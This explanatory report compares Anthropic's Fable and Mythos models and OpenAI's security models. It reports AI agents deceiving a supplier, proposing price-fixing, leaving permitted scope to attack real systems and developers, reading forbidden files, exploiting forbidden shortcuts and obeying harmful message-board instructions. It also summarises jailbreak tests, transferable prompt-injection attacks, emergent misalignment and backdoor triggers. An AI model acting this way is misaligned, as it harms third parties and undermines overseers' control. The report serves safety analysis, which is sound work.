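Fable 5 has the same weights, so it has the same tendency to deceive people when deception seems to help with a task. Whether users see it depends on the task and the safeguards.

Fable's cybersecurity classifiers would very likely have flagged a hacking task, and then either Opus 4.8 would have taken over or the work would have stopped. This might not have happened immediately, since the classifiers took an average of 27 turns to flag an ExploitBench episode.

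The classifiers offer much less protection when an agent deceives people in the course of ordinary business. In Andon Labs' simulated vending-machine business, no request triggered Fable 5's fallback, and the model falsely told a supplier that a competitor had offered lower prices. In a version with several competing agents, it was the only model to propose fixing prices, which it described in its reasoning as "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation" before going ahead. It refused to commit insurance fraud, even under pressure. These offenses are milder than AISI's case and happened in a simulation, but they show that the public version will also deceive others to reach a goal when no classifier intervenes.

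Findings about the public version can also apply to the restricted one. Before the September release, an outside tester found that Fable 5.1 had used a flaw in a test environment to read files it wasn't supposed to reach, once in thousands of trials. The tester then searched its older records and found that Fable 5 had done the same. Anthropic rated the incident low in severity, partly because the models hadn't tried to hide what they did. Since the behavior came from weights that Mythos shares, the finding applies to Mythos as well.

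The rate of nine in 43 does not apply to ordinary use of either product. In some runs, AISI had set up the task incorrectly, so the agent believed it could succeed only by going outside the permitted scope. AISI also had not told the agents to leave real people alone. But AISI notes that some agents misbehaved even when they had the information needed to solve the task properly.

As of August, AISI had found mixed evidence on how far the agent had believed it was in a fictional scenario, and could not yet reach a conclusion.

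AISI also wrote that the configurations it tested are not commercially available. This is more reassuring for users of Fable than for organizations with Mythos. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* notes that Mythos 5 comes without the safety classifiers built into Fable 5. An organization that connected Mythos 5 to the internet for security work would have had a setup much like AISI's.

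Models are commonly tested without classifiers, so similar behavior is likely to appear first in restricted configurations. Anthropic has described four other incidents in which Claude models, running without cybersecurity safeguards in a partner's tests, gained unauthorized access to real systems. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them.

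Anthropic's audit hadn't caught any of this. In September, the company acknowledged that outside evaluators had found the recent incidents. It listed the audit's blind spots, which included very long tasks, groups of agents and tasks that are impossible without breaking the rules. AISI's case involved all three to some extent. Anthropic also raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", citing incidents in cybersecurity tests. That assessment covers both the public and restricted models, so Anthropic did not dismiss the incidents because of the missing classifiers.

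### Later versions

Anthropic added scenarios about escaping from test environments to its September audit. Mythos 5.1 tried to reach resources outside its environment significantly less often than Mythos 5 did. It was also less likely to take dangerous actions after deciding that its situation wasn't real. Fable 5.1 should share these improvements on requests it answers itself, but people still using Fable 5 don't benefit from the change in weights.

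Anthropic's alignment tests for version 5.2 again covered escapes from test environments and impossible tasks. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) uses "Mythos" for both products, naming Fable only where they differ in an important way, and tentatively agrees with Anthropic that the risk from misalignment remains low.

Any change in alignment should carry over to Fable 5.2 on requests that Fable handles itself. Flagged cybersecurity requests still go to Opus 4.8, so the new weights don't improve the product's behavior on those.

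## What keeps the shared dangerous abilities out of public hands?

A model's hacking skill is in its weights, just as its tendency to deceive is. Fable therefore has all the cybersecurity and biology abilities that led Anthropic to restrict Mythos. The safeguards around Fable, the vetting of Mythos customers and the security of the weights keep the public from freely using these abilities.

### What the public version holds back

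In June, Anthropic measured Mythos 5's hacking skills with all safeguards off. The table compares Mythos 5 with Opus 4.8, which answers the cybersecurity requests that Fable's classifiers flag.

| Test | What the figure measures | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firefox 147 | Attempts that produced a full working exploit | 88.4% | 8.8% |
| ExploitBench | Average number of 16 steps toward an exploit | 10.75 | 5.56 |
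| OSS-Fuzz | Targets on which the model could at least write to memory it shouldn't | 32.4% | 18.2% |
| CyberGym | Known flaws reproduced on the first try | 83.8% | 78.1% |

The two models are about equally good at reproducing known flaws, but they differ widely in their ability to turn a flaw into an attack. In the Firefox test, each model received crashes found by an older Claude model and had to turn one into code that could read and copy a secret. Opus 4.8 often gained partial control of the program but rarely got further. The test leaves out some of the browser's defenses, so succeeding in it wouldn't be enough to attack a real user.

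AISI judged that Mythos 5 could attack small company networks with weak security once it had access to them. The gap between the restricted model and the fallback has since grown. In September, Mythos 5.1 produced a working exploit in 98.0% of attempts against Firefox, according to Anthropic, while Opus 4.8 remained the fallback.

Anthropic published no Fable scores on these four tests. It reasoned that the classifiers fire so consistently that a Fable user gets roughly Opus 4.8's performance. This reasoning is not quite conclusive, because Fable may make progress before the classifiers fire. The launch post gives more direct evidence from cybersecurity tests in which Anthropic blocked flagged requests instead of passing them to Opus. Fable 5 made no progress in those tests, but nobody was trying to get around the safeguards.

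In biology, the fallback model is much closer to Mythos in ability. Opus 5 now answers flagged biology requests. On a test of virology questions with images, it scored 0.55, compared with 0.58 for Mythos 5.1 and an average of 0.221 for human experts. Anthropic describes Mythos 5.1's overall lead over Opus 5 in biology as modest. Sending a request to Opus 5 instead therefore withholds little knowledge, so most of the protection has to come from Opus 5's own safeguards, including classifiers that block requests related to biological weapons.

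Anthropic treats both Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 as able to give significant help to someone with basic technical training who wants to make a known chemical or biological weapon. It concluded that neither model can replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one, but for Mythos 5 it called that conclusion "a much less clear and obvious judgment" than for earlier models.

### How well the safeguards have held

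A jailbreak is a technique for getting past a model's safeguards. A universal jailbreak works on most or all tasks in a field such as hacking. Anthropic expects Fable's safeguards to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts, though it doesn't expect them to be unbreakable. It hopes to detect and stop a successful jailbreak before anyone can use it at scale.

The table shows the main outside tests of the cybersecurity safeguards.

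| Tester | Target | Effort | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | Fable 5 | A few hours | Answers to single questions about offensive hacking |
| AISI | Fable 5 | About two more days | Some multi-step malicious work, but no reliable completion of long tasks |
| Private contest | Fable 5 | 2,000 submissions | No successes |
| Public contest | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About 1,000 hours and 100,000 attempts | Two successes, both on simpler tasks |
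| Trajectory Labs | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | Two efforts of about five days each | One working Firefox exploit and several simpler tasks |
| Trajectory Labs | Fable 5.1 | About 74 hours and 6,500 requests | No working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone |
| 10a Labs | Fable 5.1 | Over 6,700 prompts | Nothing that an attacker could use as a weapon |

None of these testers had found a universal jailbreak when Anthropic published the results, though AISI had made progress toward one and was still testing when Fable 5 launched.

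AISI succeeded quickly with single questions, but another test in the June system card had a different result. A partner that Anthropic doesn't name tried 30 publicly known jailbreaks on Fable 5, and the model complied with none of the harmful single requests. The results probably differ because AISI's specialists developed their own technique. Fable 5's safeguards therefore seem strong against people who copy jailbreaks from the internet but weaker against experts with a few days to work. AISI cautioned that the time and effort it spent don't measure how robust Fable's safeguards are compared with other models'.

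The launch post says that an outside contest produced no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours. According to the system card, those hours came from the public contest, in which people attacked Opus 4.8 with the same classifier as Fable but a different probe. Only the much smaller private contest tested Fable itself, and its participants couldn't automate attacks through the API or rewind a conversation after a block. Anthropic acknowledges these limits. The 1,000 hours are good evidence about the classifier but weaker evidence about the product the public uses.

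Anthropic's internal test had fewer of these restrictions. An automated attacker had up to 400 turns and could go back whenever the safeguards blocked it. It completed 5% of short hacking tasks with Fable 5, and 57% with Opus 4.8 under its usual safeguards. In September, Anthropic revised the test and found Fable 5.1 about as robust as Fable 5. Gray Swan's automated attacker, also run on Fable 5.1, obtained no working exploits in 24 scenarios. It got useful answers to two of 200 questions, neither among the 100 that Gray Swan had classed as harmful.

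These results may not apply to Fable 5.2, because Anthropic has to fit the probe to each new set of weights. A technique that failed on 5.1 could work on 5.2, or the other way around.

There is also more evidence about the cybersecurity safeguards than the biology ones. Both system cards have a section on attempts to break the cybersecurity safeguards, but neither has a comparable section for biology, where the fallback model's knowledge nearly matches that of Mythos.

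### Vetting and stolen weights

Someone who can't get past Fable's safeguards might instead try to access Mythos by deceiving Anthropic's reviewers or taking over a vetted customer's account. This becomes easier as Anthropic accepts more customers through its verification programs.

Anyone who stole the model's weights would bypass both the safeguards and the vetting. They could run the model on their own computers, where Anthropic could not cut off their access. In June, Anthropic conceded that a determined state could have a significant chance of getting Mythos 5's biology abilities, through theft or some other means. It added that it did not believe such states were prioritizing this, or that the risk was higher than for other models on the market.

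That comparison is only partly reassuring, because if two models are equally easy to steal, the theft of the more capable one does more harm. Accordingly, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophe from new chemical or biological weapons as low but higher than for any previous model.

Theft is also much harder to undo than a jailbreak, because Anthropic can't recall a stolen file. After a jailbreak, it can retrain a classifier in a couple of weeks, as it did in June.

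Fable and Mythos have the same weights, so a thief could get Mythos's abilities by stealing the weights from a server running either product. Serving Fable to the public probably takes far more machines than serving Mythos to vetted organizations. General release may therefore increase the number of places from which someone could steal the weights, however good Fable's classifiers are.

### The cost to legitimate users

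Fable 5's safeguards fired in less than 5% of sessions at launch. Most of those sessions were probably harmless, because few users are malicious. For example, if one session in 1,000 were malicious, and the safeguards flagged 5% of all sessions, including every malicious one, then 49 of every 50 flagged sessions would be harmless. Anthropic accepted many false alarms so that it could release Fable sooner.

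Users noticed the safeguards. In June, Mowshowitz thought Fable 5 was "very obviously" the best model but gave "four good reasons to often not use" it, and called the safeguards the obvious problem. When Fable 5 came back in July, its new classifier flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. According to paddo, users were convinced the model had become dumber. An outside benchmarking firm took a day to find that the weights hadn't changed and that the hardest tasks were being sent to Opus 4.8.

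Independent testers had similar trouble. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems*, from DeepLearning.AI, reports that several organizations couldn't fully evaluate Fable 5 and that its fallback rate on ProgramBench was 100%. This benchmark asks a model to rebuild a program from its compiled form and documentation. The task is legitimate, but a classifier may flag it as reverse engineering, which attackers use on programs whose source code they don't have. Some evaluators also withheld their private test questions because Anthropic now keeps customers' data for 30 days.

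Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0 and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%, a five-point gap that is one measure of the loss in performance. Each score has a standard error of 1.6 to 2 points, so the gap is probably real but could be much smaller or larger. For version 5, the gap on this benchmark was about three points (45% to 42%).

The loss also depends on what happens to a flagged task. Opus may still solve the task if it takes over, but if the API only blocks the request, which is the default, the task scores zero. Developers who keep that default may therefore lose more than a benchmark run with fallback suggests.

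#### Fewer false alarms

Anthropic has since relaxed the safeguards in several areas. Starting with Fable 5.1, they allow users to look for vulnerabilities in source code but not in compiled programs. Anthropic explains that defenders usually have the source code, whereas attackers often don't. The change removes little protection, because weaker public models have caught up with Mythos at finding flaws. On OSS-Fuzz, Opus 5 caused at least a crash in 79.4% of trials, compared with 78.7% for Mythos 5.1. Mythos is still much better at building exploits, which Fable's safeguards still block.

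Fable 5.1 also interrupts defensive work, such as secure coding, fixing known flaws and responding to incidents, much less often than Fable 5 did. It still blocks more of this work than Opus 5 does.

The loss in performance may be smaller in version 5.2. Fable 5.2 scored 0.7 points below Mythos 5.2 on Terminal-Bench-Science, well within the margin of error for tests of this kind. This gap isn't directly comparable to the one on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which is a different benchmark.

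### The June suspension

The US government's order of June 12 shows that getting past the safeguards on one product can affect access to both. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. that Friday and cited national security authorities, but gave no details of the concern. The ban on access by foreign nationals included Anthropic employees. Other Claude models, including Opus 4.8, stayed available.

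The government's reasoning is known mainly from Anthropic's account. In the Amazon researchers' report that prompted the order, Fable 5 identified vulnerabilities and, in one case, wrote code to demonstrate an exploit. That could have alarmed officials because Fable 5 shares its weights with the restricted model, so if its safeguards fail, any member of the public may be able to use the abilities that Anthropic had reserved for vetted defenders. A similar bypass of Opus 4.8 would have exposed a much weaker model.

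Anthropic replied that the bypass had revealed nothing dangerous. It tested other models and found that Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could identify the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it tried, including its small model Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. Anthropic described the behavior as a borderline case that its safeguards blocked only out of caution. It also argued that if a narrow jailbreak justified withdrawing a product, no leading developer could release a new model.

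Anthropic's tests are good evidence that this output gave attackers little they couldn't get elsewhere. They are weaker evidence about what else the technique might have unlocked, since a weak model can match a strong one on an easy task and fail on a hard one. But because the order took effect immediately and gave no details, Anthropic had little chance to test for this before hundreds of millions of people lost access.

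The dispute ended with a new Anthropic classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. Researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Commerce Department, tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, found both extraordinarily strong. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to models and their safeguards, and began working with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for jailbreak severity. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the government had worked with the company "to analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

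Some US organizations regained access to the restricted version, Mythos 5, before the public version returned. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, so officials learned nothing new about it from a bypass of Fable's classifiers, and Anthropic knew who was using Mythos 5. Those users had still lost access for two weeks because of a weakness in Fable, which they may not have been using.

### The November pause

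Anthropic made the second decision itself. On November 30, three weeks after the release of version 5.2, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had paused general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve. The pause applies to future products, unlike the June order, which removed products already on sale.

The pause puts Anthropic's next model in roughly the position Mythos Preview was in in April. It covers only general release, so Anthropic can apparently still offer a new model to vetted users first. The public would also have to wait for the model's harmless abilities, because they come in the same weights as the dangerous ones.

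Better filters would not prevent theft, because thieves can steal a model's weights as soon as it has been trained, even if Anthropic never sells it. Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the start of pretraining for its next model by at least six weeks, to January, partly to improve its security.

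## What carries over when the versions have different weights?

Fable and Mythos have the same weights, so they can differ only in what Anthropic places around the model. OpenAI also reserves its strongest hacking help for vetted customers, but it does so partly by training a different model. Testers can't assume that results from OpenAI's public model apply to the restricted one, because the two may have different dispositions.

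### OpenAI's three levels of access

OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) describes the three levels at which the company offered GPT-5.5 for security work in May 2026.

| Access | Weights | What changes | Typical work |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, the default | GPT-5.5 | Standard safeguards | General use, programming |
| GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access for Cyber | GPT-5.5 | Classifiers refuse vetted users less often | Malware analysis, reverse engineering, checking patches |
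| GPT-5.5-Cyber | GPT-5.5 after further training | A more permissive model, with stricter checks on users and accounts | Authorized attacks on an organization's own systems |

OpenAI illustrated the levels with two requests. The first was for a working exploit for a published flaw in React, a tool for building websites. Default GPT-5.5 either triggered a safety warning or declined and offered a harmless scanner, while GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access wrote the exploit. The second was to run the exploit against a live address. GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access declined, but GPT-5.5-Cyber built the attack, ran it on a test server and reported which operating system the server used.

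OpenAI says in a help article that approval for Trusted Access doesn't remove every safeguard or refusal and doesn't automatically include GPT-5.5-Cyber. Customers may use the approved account only for internal security work and can't build products for outsiders on it.

The May post contains no safety scores for GPT-5.5-Cyber. OpenAI wrote that it did not intend this preview to be much more capable than GPT-5.5 and had "primarily trained" it to be more permissive. OpenAI had a better reason to rely on existing tests for GPT-5.5 Pro, which is the same underlying model as GPT-5.5 with more computation running in parallel. The *GPT-5.5 System Card* treats GPT-5.5's safety results as "strong proxies" for Pro, with separate tests where the extra computation could matter. That argument doesn't apply to GPT-5.5-Cyber, because OpenAI deliberately retrained its refusals.

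### How much of a refusal is in the weights?

By August, OpenAI had renamed the levels and published figures on how much each one changes. *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) introduced Daybreak Blue, which gives approved defenders the general model GPT-5.6 Sol without its system-level cybersecurity safeguards, and Daybreak Red, which gives them models trained for security work. OpenAI made the newest of those models, GPT-5.6-Cyber, by training Sol further. It measured how often each model completed requests for advanced offensive work, such as bypassing a login or chaining exploits together.

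| Model and access | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol with public safeguards | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol through Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber | 95.0% |

Removing the safeguards around Sol raised the rate by half a percentage point, and further training raised it by another 93 points. Sol's weights alone therefore stopped almost all of these requests.

The half point may still understate how much the safeguards can block. If the filters and the model block mostly the same requests, removing either one changes little while the other remains. To measure how much the filters can stop by themselves, OpenAI would have to run GPT-5.6-Cyber behind the public safeguards, a combination the August figures don't include.

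The difference from Anthropic's approach matters most when a customer's account is stolen. A stolen Mythos account gives the thief a model that still has its trained refusals, and Mythos 5 refused about 90% of malicious coding requests in June. OpenAI has trained the model available through Daybreak Red accounts to comply with many such requests, so preventing misuse of a stolen account depends more on identity checks and monitoring. OpenAI began requiring hardware security keys for individual Daybreak accounts in September.

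Further training also changed the model's abilities unevenly. GPT-5.6-Cyber beat Sol at turning known flaws into exploits on the ExploitGym benchmark, but did worse at finding flaws and writing them up. OpenAI attributes the weaker results to shorter, less detailed reports. On the harder ExploitBench, Sol did best within the standard limit of 300 turns, and the gap narrowed when OpenAI allowed 600. OpenAI assessed GPT-5.6-Cyber's hacking abilities separately before launch and placed the model in the "High" tier of its risk framework, below the top tier, "Critical". It promised a system card with more tests later.

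### The GPT-6 generation

OpenAI's next security model, GPT-6 Cyber, came with its own system card (linked from the November 5 announcement, *GPT‑6 Cyber*). OpenAI made the model from GPT-6 Astra, its leading general model, and trained it to attack only targets that a researcher has authorized. The need for this restriction had become clear in July, when agents in OpenAI's test environments broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while working on an assigned task.

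*OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber* (Riley, 2026) describes the launch test, which drew on that incident. The model gets a difficult hacking assignment, surrounded by services that are deliberately easy to break into, and attacking any of those services counts as a violation. Without safety instructions, GPT-6 Cyber committed violations in 0.07% of runs, compared with 5.51% for GPT-5.6-Cyber. OpenAI observed no violations by GPT-6 Cyber when it was given the instructions.

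This comparison shows progress from one security model to the next. It doesn't show whether GPT-6 Cyber's restraint comes from Astra or from the further training, because that would require comparing it with Astra under the same conditions.

Astra's abilities carried over well. OpenAI put both models in the Critical tier for cybersecurity and reported that GPT-6 Cyber did better on most hacking tasks. Riley notes that Irregular, an outside AI security lab, found the two broadly comparable except on long tasks with many steps, where GPT-6 Cyber was stronger. Together with the August figures, these results suggest that a developer can retrain a model's refusals almost completely while keeping most of its skills.

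OpenAI initially gave the model to only a small number of approved customers, out of concern that it could "supercharge cyberattacks" in the wrong hands, according to *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* (Shao, 2026). By default, those customers' API requests must come from approved networks.

Some customers may not notice when the weights change. OpenAI's *Daybreak Red* page for developers lists a model name ending in "latest", an alias for whichever security model OpenAI currently assigns to it. In September 2026 that model was GPT-5.6-Cyber. If OpenAI assigns a newer model, a customer's program will run on different weights even though the customer has changed nothing.

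### Why further training breaks the inference

Further training, often called fine-tuning, changes the model's weights to reduce error on new examples. Those same weights hold everything else the model has learned, and the procedure does nothing to preserve the model's other behavior unless the developer adds examples or constraints to protect it. Most of the model's good behavior may remain, but the developer can only find out by testing.

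The classic demonstration is *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), by Qi, Zeng, Xie and colleagues. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama 2, then gave them 330 harmful requests. Training GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples, which cost less than 20 cents, raised its rate of harmful answers from 1.8% to 88.8%. Training on Alpaca, a public collection of ordinary, harmless instructions and answers, also raised the rate, from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama 2.

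Qi and other colleagues later offered an explanation in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024). They found that safety training had mostly changed the first few words of a reply. A model usually goes on to refuse after "I cannot" and to help after "Sure, here is". Fine-tuning on ordinary helpful answers makes openings like "Sure, here is" more likely, so the model refuses less often. When they limited how much fine-tuning could change the opening words, the models kept more of their refusals.

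These models are much older than GPT-5.5, and developers have since improved their safety training, so the percentages don't predict what would happen to a current model. The finding that harmless training data doesn't guarantee a harmless result still matters.

#### Narrow training with broad effects

OpenAI wanted its Cyber models to refuse less, so some of the loss of refusals is intended. Unintended changes are a bigger concern. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan, Warncke and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on 6,000 programming examples in which the assistant inserted security holes into code without telling the user. They then asked it open-ended questions that had nothing to do with code. On eight selected questions, the trained model gave misaligned answers, such as saying that AI should enslave humans, about 20% of the time. The original GPT-4o never did. On a broader set of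 questions that the researchers had chosen in advance, the trained model's rate was about 6%.

One of their control experiments is directly relevant to security models. The assistant wrote the same insecure code, but the user asked for it openly, for a computer security class. Models trained on this version did not become broadly misaligned. The difference must therefore come from the context, in which the assistant was no longer deceiving anyone.

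A developer can therefore probably train a model to write exploits without making it malicious in general, provided the examples make clear that the work is legitimate. The developer still needs to measure whether the training succeeded. A test could easily miss the problem, since the backdoored models in the same paper seemed normal and misbehaved only when the request contained a particular trigger phrase.

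The damage may also be easy to repair. OpenAI researchers reported in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) that a few hundred harmless examples were enough to restore a misaligned model's good behavior. The paper traces the misalignment to patterns in the model's activations that resemble a "misaligned persona" and are strengthened by narrow fine-tuning. If that is right, narrow training has broad effects because it changes which character the model plays when answering any kind of question.

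#### Does resistance to prompt injection survive?

The most relevant evidence comes from fine-tuning small open models on security data. In *Analysing Safety Risks in LLMs Fine-Tuned with Pseudo-Malicious Cyber Security Data* (2025), ElZemity, Arief and Li fine-tuned four models on material about malware, phishing and similar subjects. All four became less safe. Mistral 7B, for instance, failed 9.1% of prompt injection tests before fine-tuning and 68.7% afterward.

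The researchers then rewrote the training examples to include explicit warnings and ethical considerations. Models trained on the rewritten examples were as safe as before or safer, and they kept most of their technical skill. As in the experiment with insecure code, how the examples presented the work mattered as much as its subject.

This evidence points to a risk for GPT-5.5-Cyber but is a poor basis for estimating its size. The models tested were tiny by current standards, and the tests mostly put the attack in the prompt itself instead of in a file or web page that an agent reads. A large developer can also include injection attacks in the further training to help maintain the model's resistance. OpenAI does this for its general models with an automated attacker, GPT-Red. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra resisted 99.79% of the attacks in an internal test of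 hidden instructions, up from 96.23% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

The parent model's score is therefore a poor predictor of the scores of models derived from it. Security models also need this resistance more than most models do, because people use them on hostile material.

### What a common origin does pass on

Two models that start from the same weights remain connected even after their training diverges. *Subliminal Learning* (2025), by Cloud, Le, Chua and colleagues, offers odd evidence of this. The researchers told one copy of OpenAI's small model GPT-4.1 nano, the teacher, that it loved owls. They then had it generate thousands of number sequences and discarded any output that contained anything besides numbers. They trained a second copy, the student, on 10,000 of these sequences. The student then named the owl as its favorite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12% before the training.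 Numbers from a teacher without the owl preference had no such effect.

Harmful traits passed from teacher to student in the same way. When the teacher had become misaligned through training on insecure code, its students gave misaligned answers up to about 10% of the time, even though the researchers had filtered out numbers with sinister associations, such as 666.

#### The mechanism

The researchers proved a simple version of the effect mathematically. Suppose a teacher and a student start with identical weights, and a small amount of training changes the teacher's weights by Δθ_T. The student then learns to imitate the teacher's outputs on any set of inputs.

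Let J be the matrix that records how much each output on those inputs changes when each weight changes. The teacher's outputs now differ from the student's by about J Δθ_T. One small step of training, of size η, adjusts the student's weights to reduce that difference:

Δθ_S ≈ η Jᵀ J Δθ_T

To see whether the student has moved in the teacher's direction, multiply the two changes together:

Δθ_S · Δθ_T ≈ η |J Δθ_T|² ≥ 0

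A squared length can't be negative, so the student never moves away from the teacher, and it moves closer whenever the teacher's outputs on those inputs have changed at all. If the teacher's change increased its preference for owls, the student's step will generally do the same, even when the inputs are only about numbers.

The argument depends on the models starting with identical weights. J describes how one particular set of weights produces its outputs. A model with different weights would need different internal changes to make the same adjustment to its outputs, and those changes needn't have anything to do with owls.

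#### Its limits

The experimental results match the theory. Traits usually failed to pass between models with different starting weights, such as GPT-4.1 nano and Alibaba's Qwen2.5. They also failed to pass between GPT-4.1 and the smaller GPT-4.1 mini and nano, despite the shared name. The exception was GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o. An OpenAI developer told the researchers that these two models had started from the same weights.

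Cloud and colleagues call the shared starting point a base model, although in most of their experiments it was a finished assistant. The effect is also fragile. In the open model they tried, preferences for some animals didn't transfer at all. In *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning* (2025), Schrodi, Kempf, Barez and Brox traced the effect to a small number of tokens where teachers with different preferences would have produced different tokens, and found that rewording the prompts usually suppressed it.

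Subliminal learning also requires one model to train on another's output. Developers do this routinely, as Anthropic did for Fable 5 and Mythos 5. If a model with a hidden fault generated training data for another model with the same starting weights, inspecting the data might not reveal the fault. Traits can spread this way, but there is no assurance that any particular trait has. Knowing that two models share an origin is a reason to look for the same faults in both, but not a reason to skip testing either.

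### Attacks that work on related models

Attackers can exploit a common origin more directly. *One Leak Away* (2025) considers an attacker who has the weights of a pretrained model and wants to jailbreak a private product that someone else fine-tuned from it. The attacker develops jailbreaks on the original, where every internal calculation is visible, then tries them on the product. These jailbreaks worked better on models fine-tuned from the original than on unrelated ones. Fine-tuning had changed the models' behavior but had not removed the weaknesses they inherited from the original.

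Common ancestry seems to matter because it makes models process text in similar ways. In *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025), Angell, Brinkmann and He tested 33 jailbreaks on 20 open models. A jailbreak was more likely to carry over from one model to another if it worked strongly on the first and if the two had similar activations on harmless prompts. To test whether similarity was the cause, they trained one model to imitate another's harmless answers. The models became more alike, and more jailbreaks carried over between them.

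Attacks can also carry over to models trained specifically to resist prompt injection. *Checkpoint-GCG* (2025), by Yang, Stevanoski, Meeus and de Montjoye, attacked models that developers had fine-tuned to ignore injected instructions. The method starts with an attack on an early copy of the model, saved before the defensive training has had much effect, and adapts it to each later copy in turn. Against the strongest defense, this succeeded up to 96% of the time. An outsider would rarely have those saved copies, but an attack string that the researchers developed on other models succeeded 63.9% of the time against a newly released defended model from Meta.

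Prompt injections can also carry over between models of the same brand. In *Fun-tuning*, Labunets, Pandya, Hooda and colleagues (2025) used Google's own fine-tuning service to refine attacks on Gemini models. The attacks succeeded 65% of the time against Gemini 1.5 Flash and 82% against Gemini 1.0 Pro. Earlence Fernandes, one of the researchers, told Ars Technica that an attack computed for one Gemini model would work on another "with high probability".

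Vulnerabilities therefore carry over between related models more reliably than resistance to attacks does. OpenAI has good reason to try any attack that works on GPT-6 Astra on GPT-6 Cyber right away, but GPT-6 Cyber may also be vulnerable to attacks that Astra resists, because the further training could have weakened whatever stopped them.

Opus 4.8, Fable's fallback for cybersecurity, did very badly against an attacker trained on older Claude models. Weaknesses it shares with those models may be part of the reason, but Anthropic hasn't published enough about how the models are related for outsiders to check.

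### Smaller models of the same brand

We can infer much less about two models from a shared brand name than from a known parent model. The names Opus, Sonnet and Haiku don't indicate whether Anthropic trained the smaller models separately, shrank a larger one or trained them on a larger one's answers, and each possibility would support a different inference about what carries over. OpenAI's names are no more informative. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) introduces Sol, Terra and Luna as "a new family of three models" and distinguishes them by ability, speed and cost.

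Google has been more specific about some older models. It states in technical reports that it trained Gemini 1.5 Flash and the smaller Gemini 2.5 models by distillation, in which a small model learns to reproduce a larger one's predictions. Distillation should make the small model behave visibly like the large one, and the experiments by Angell and colleagues suggest that it would also make the small model share more of the large one's weaknesses to jailbreaks. The proof behind subliminal learning wouldn't apply, because models of different sizes can't start from identical weights. The current Gemini 4 models may be related differently, since a company can change its methods with each generation.

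Sibling models can behave very differently in the same test. In September, OpenAI gave several models very hard hacking problems with an easier but forbidden shortcut available. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to exploit the shortcut in 59.6% of cases, and GPT-5.6 Luna in 19.7%. (OpenAI picked the hardest problems for this test, so these rates aren't comparable with the 5.51% for GPT-5.6-Cyber.) Luna is less capable, which helps explain why only half of its attempts succeeded, compared with almost nine in ten of Sol's, but doesn't as easily explain why it tried so much less often.

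The ranking also depends on the test. In simulated office work, where ambiguous instructions could lead an agent to make unauthorized purchases or leak private data, Luna caused bad outcomes in 19.7% of cases, Sol in 18.8% and Terra, the middle model, in 13.5%. Adding a policy on when to ask the user for confirmation cut all three rates by more than half, so the policy made a bigger difference than the choice of model.

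The next generation behaved better overall, but its members still differed.

| Test | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Sol | GPT-6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tried to exploit the forbidden shortcut | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Tried to contact other agents on a message board | 27% | 26% | 0% |
| Followed harmful instructions on the board | 0% | 11% | 0% |
| Built exploits for recently disclosed flaws | 31.5% | 5.5% | 0% |

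The message board test resembles prompt injection. During a browsing task, an agent finds a board with posts containing requests to reveal private information or approve illicit access. Astra and Sol tried to communicate through the board about equally often, but only Sol complied with the requests. A tester who examined only Astra and assumed Sol would behave the same way would have missed Sol's failures, which occurred in about one case in nine. Luna's perfect score is a little less impressive than it looks, because OpenAI calculated the rates only from runs in which the model found the board. Luna found it in 76% of runs, compared with at least 96% for the others.

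OpenAI tests models separately even when they belong to the same family. Its *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes tests of GPT-6.1 Terra, released in October, for jailbreaks, prompt injection and the forbidden shortcut. OpenAI also retested Sol and Luna on prompt injection when it updated them that month (*GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna*, 2026). Anthropic's results support testing each model separately, since Sonnet 5 resisted browser attacks better than the larger Opus 5.

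## When can tests of one version stand in for tests of another?

OpenAI's sibling models have different weights, so it has good reason to test each one. Anthropic's Fable and Mythos share the same weights, so Anthropic has more choice about which to test. In the June system card, Anthropic said it tests Mythos to learn what the underlying model can do and Fable to learn what the public will experience. It chooses between them "depending on context" and promises to note which one it used each time. The September card has the same rule.

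| Type of test | June 2026 (version 5) | September 2026 (version 5.1) | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | Helpful-only version where refusals would interfere, otherwise mostly Mythos 5 | Helpful-only version where refusals would interfere, otherwise mostly Mythos 5.1 | Refusals would hide what the model can do |
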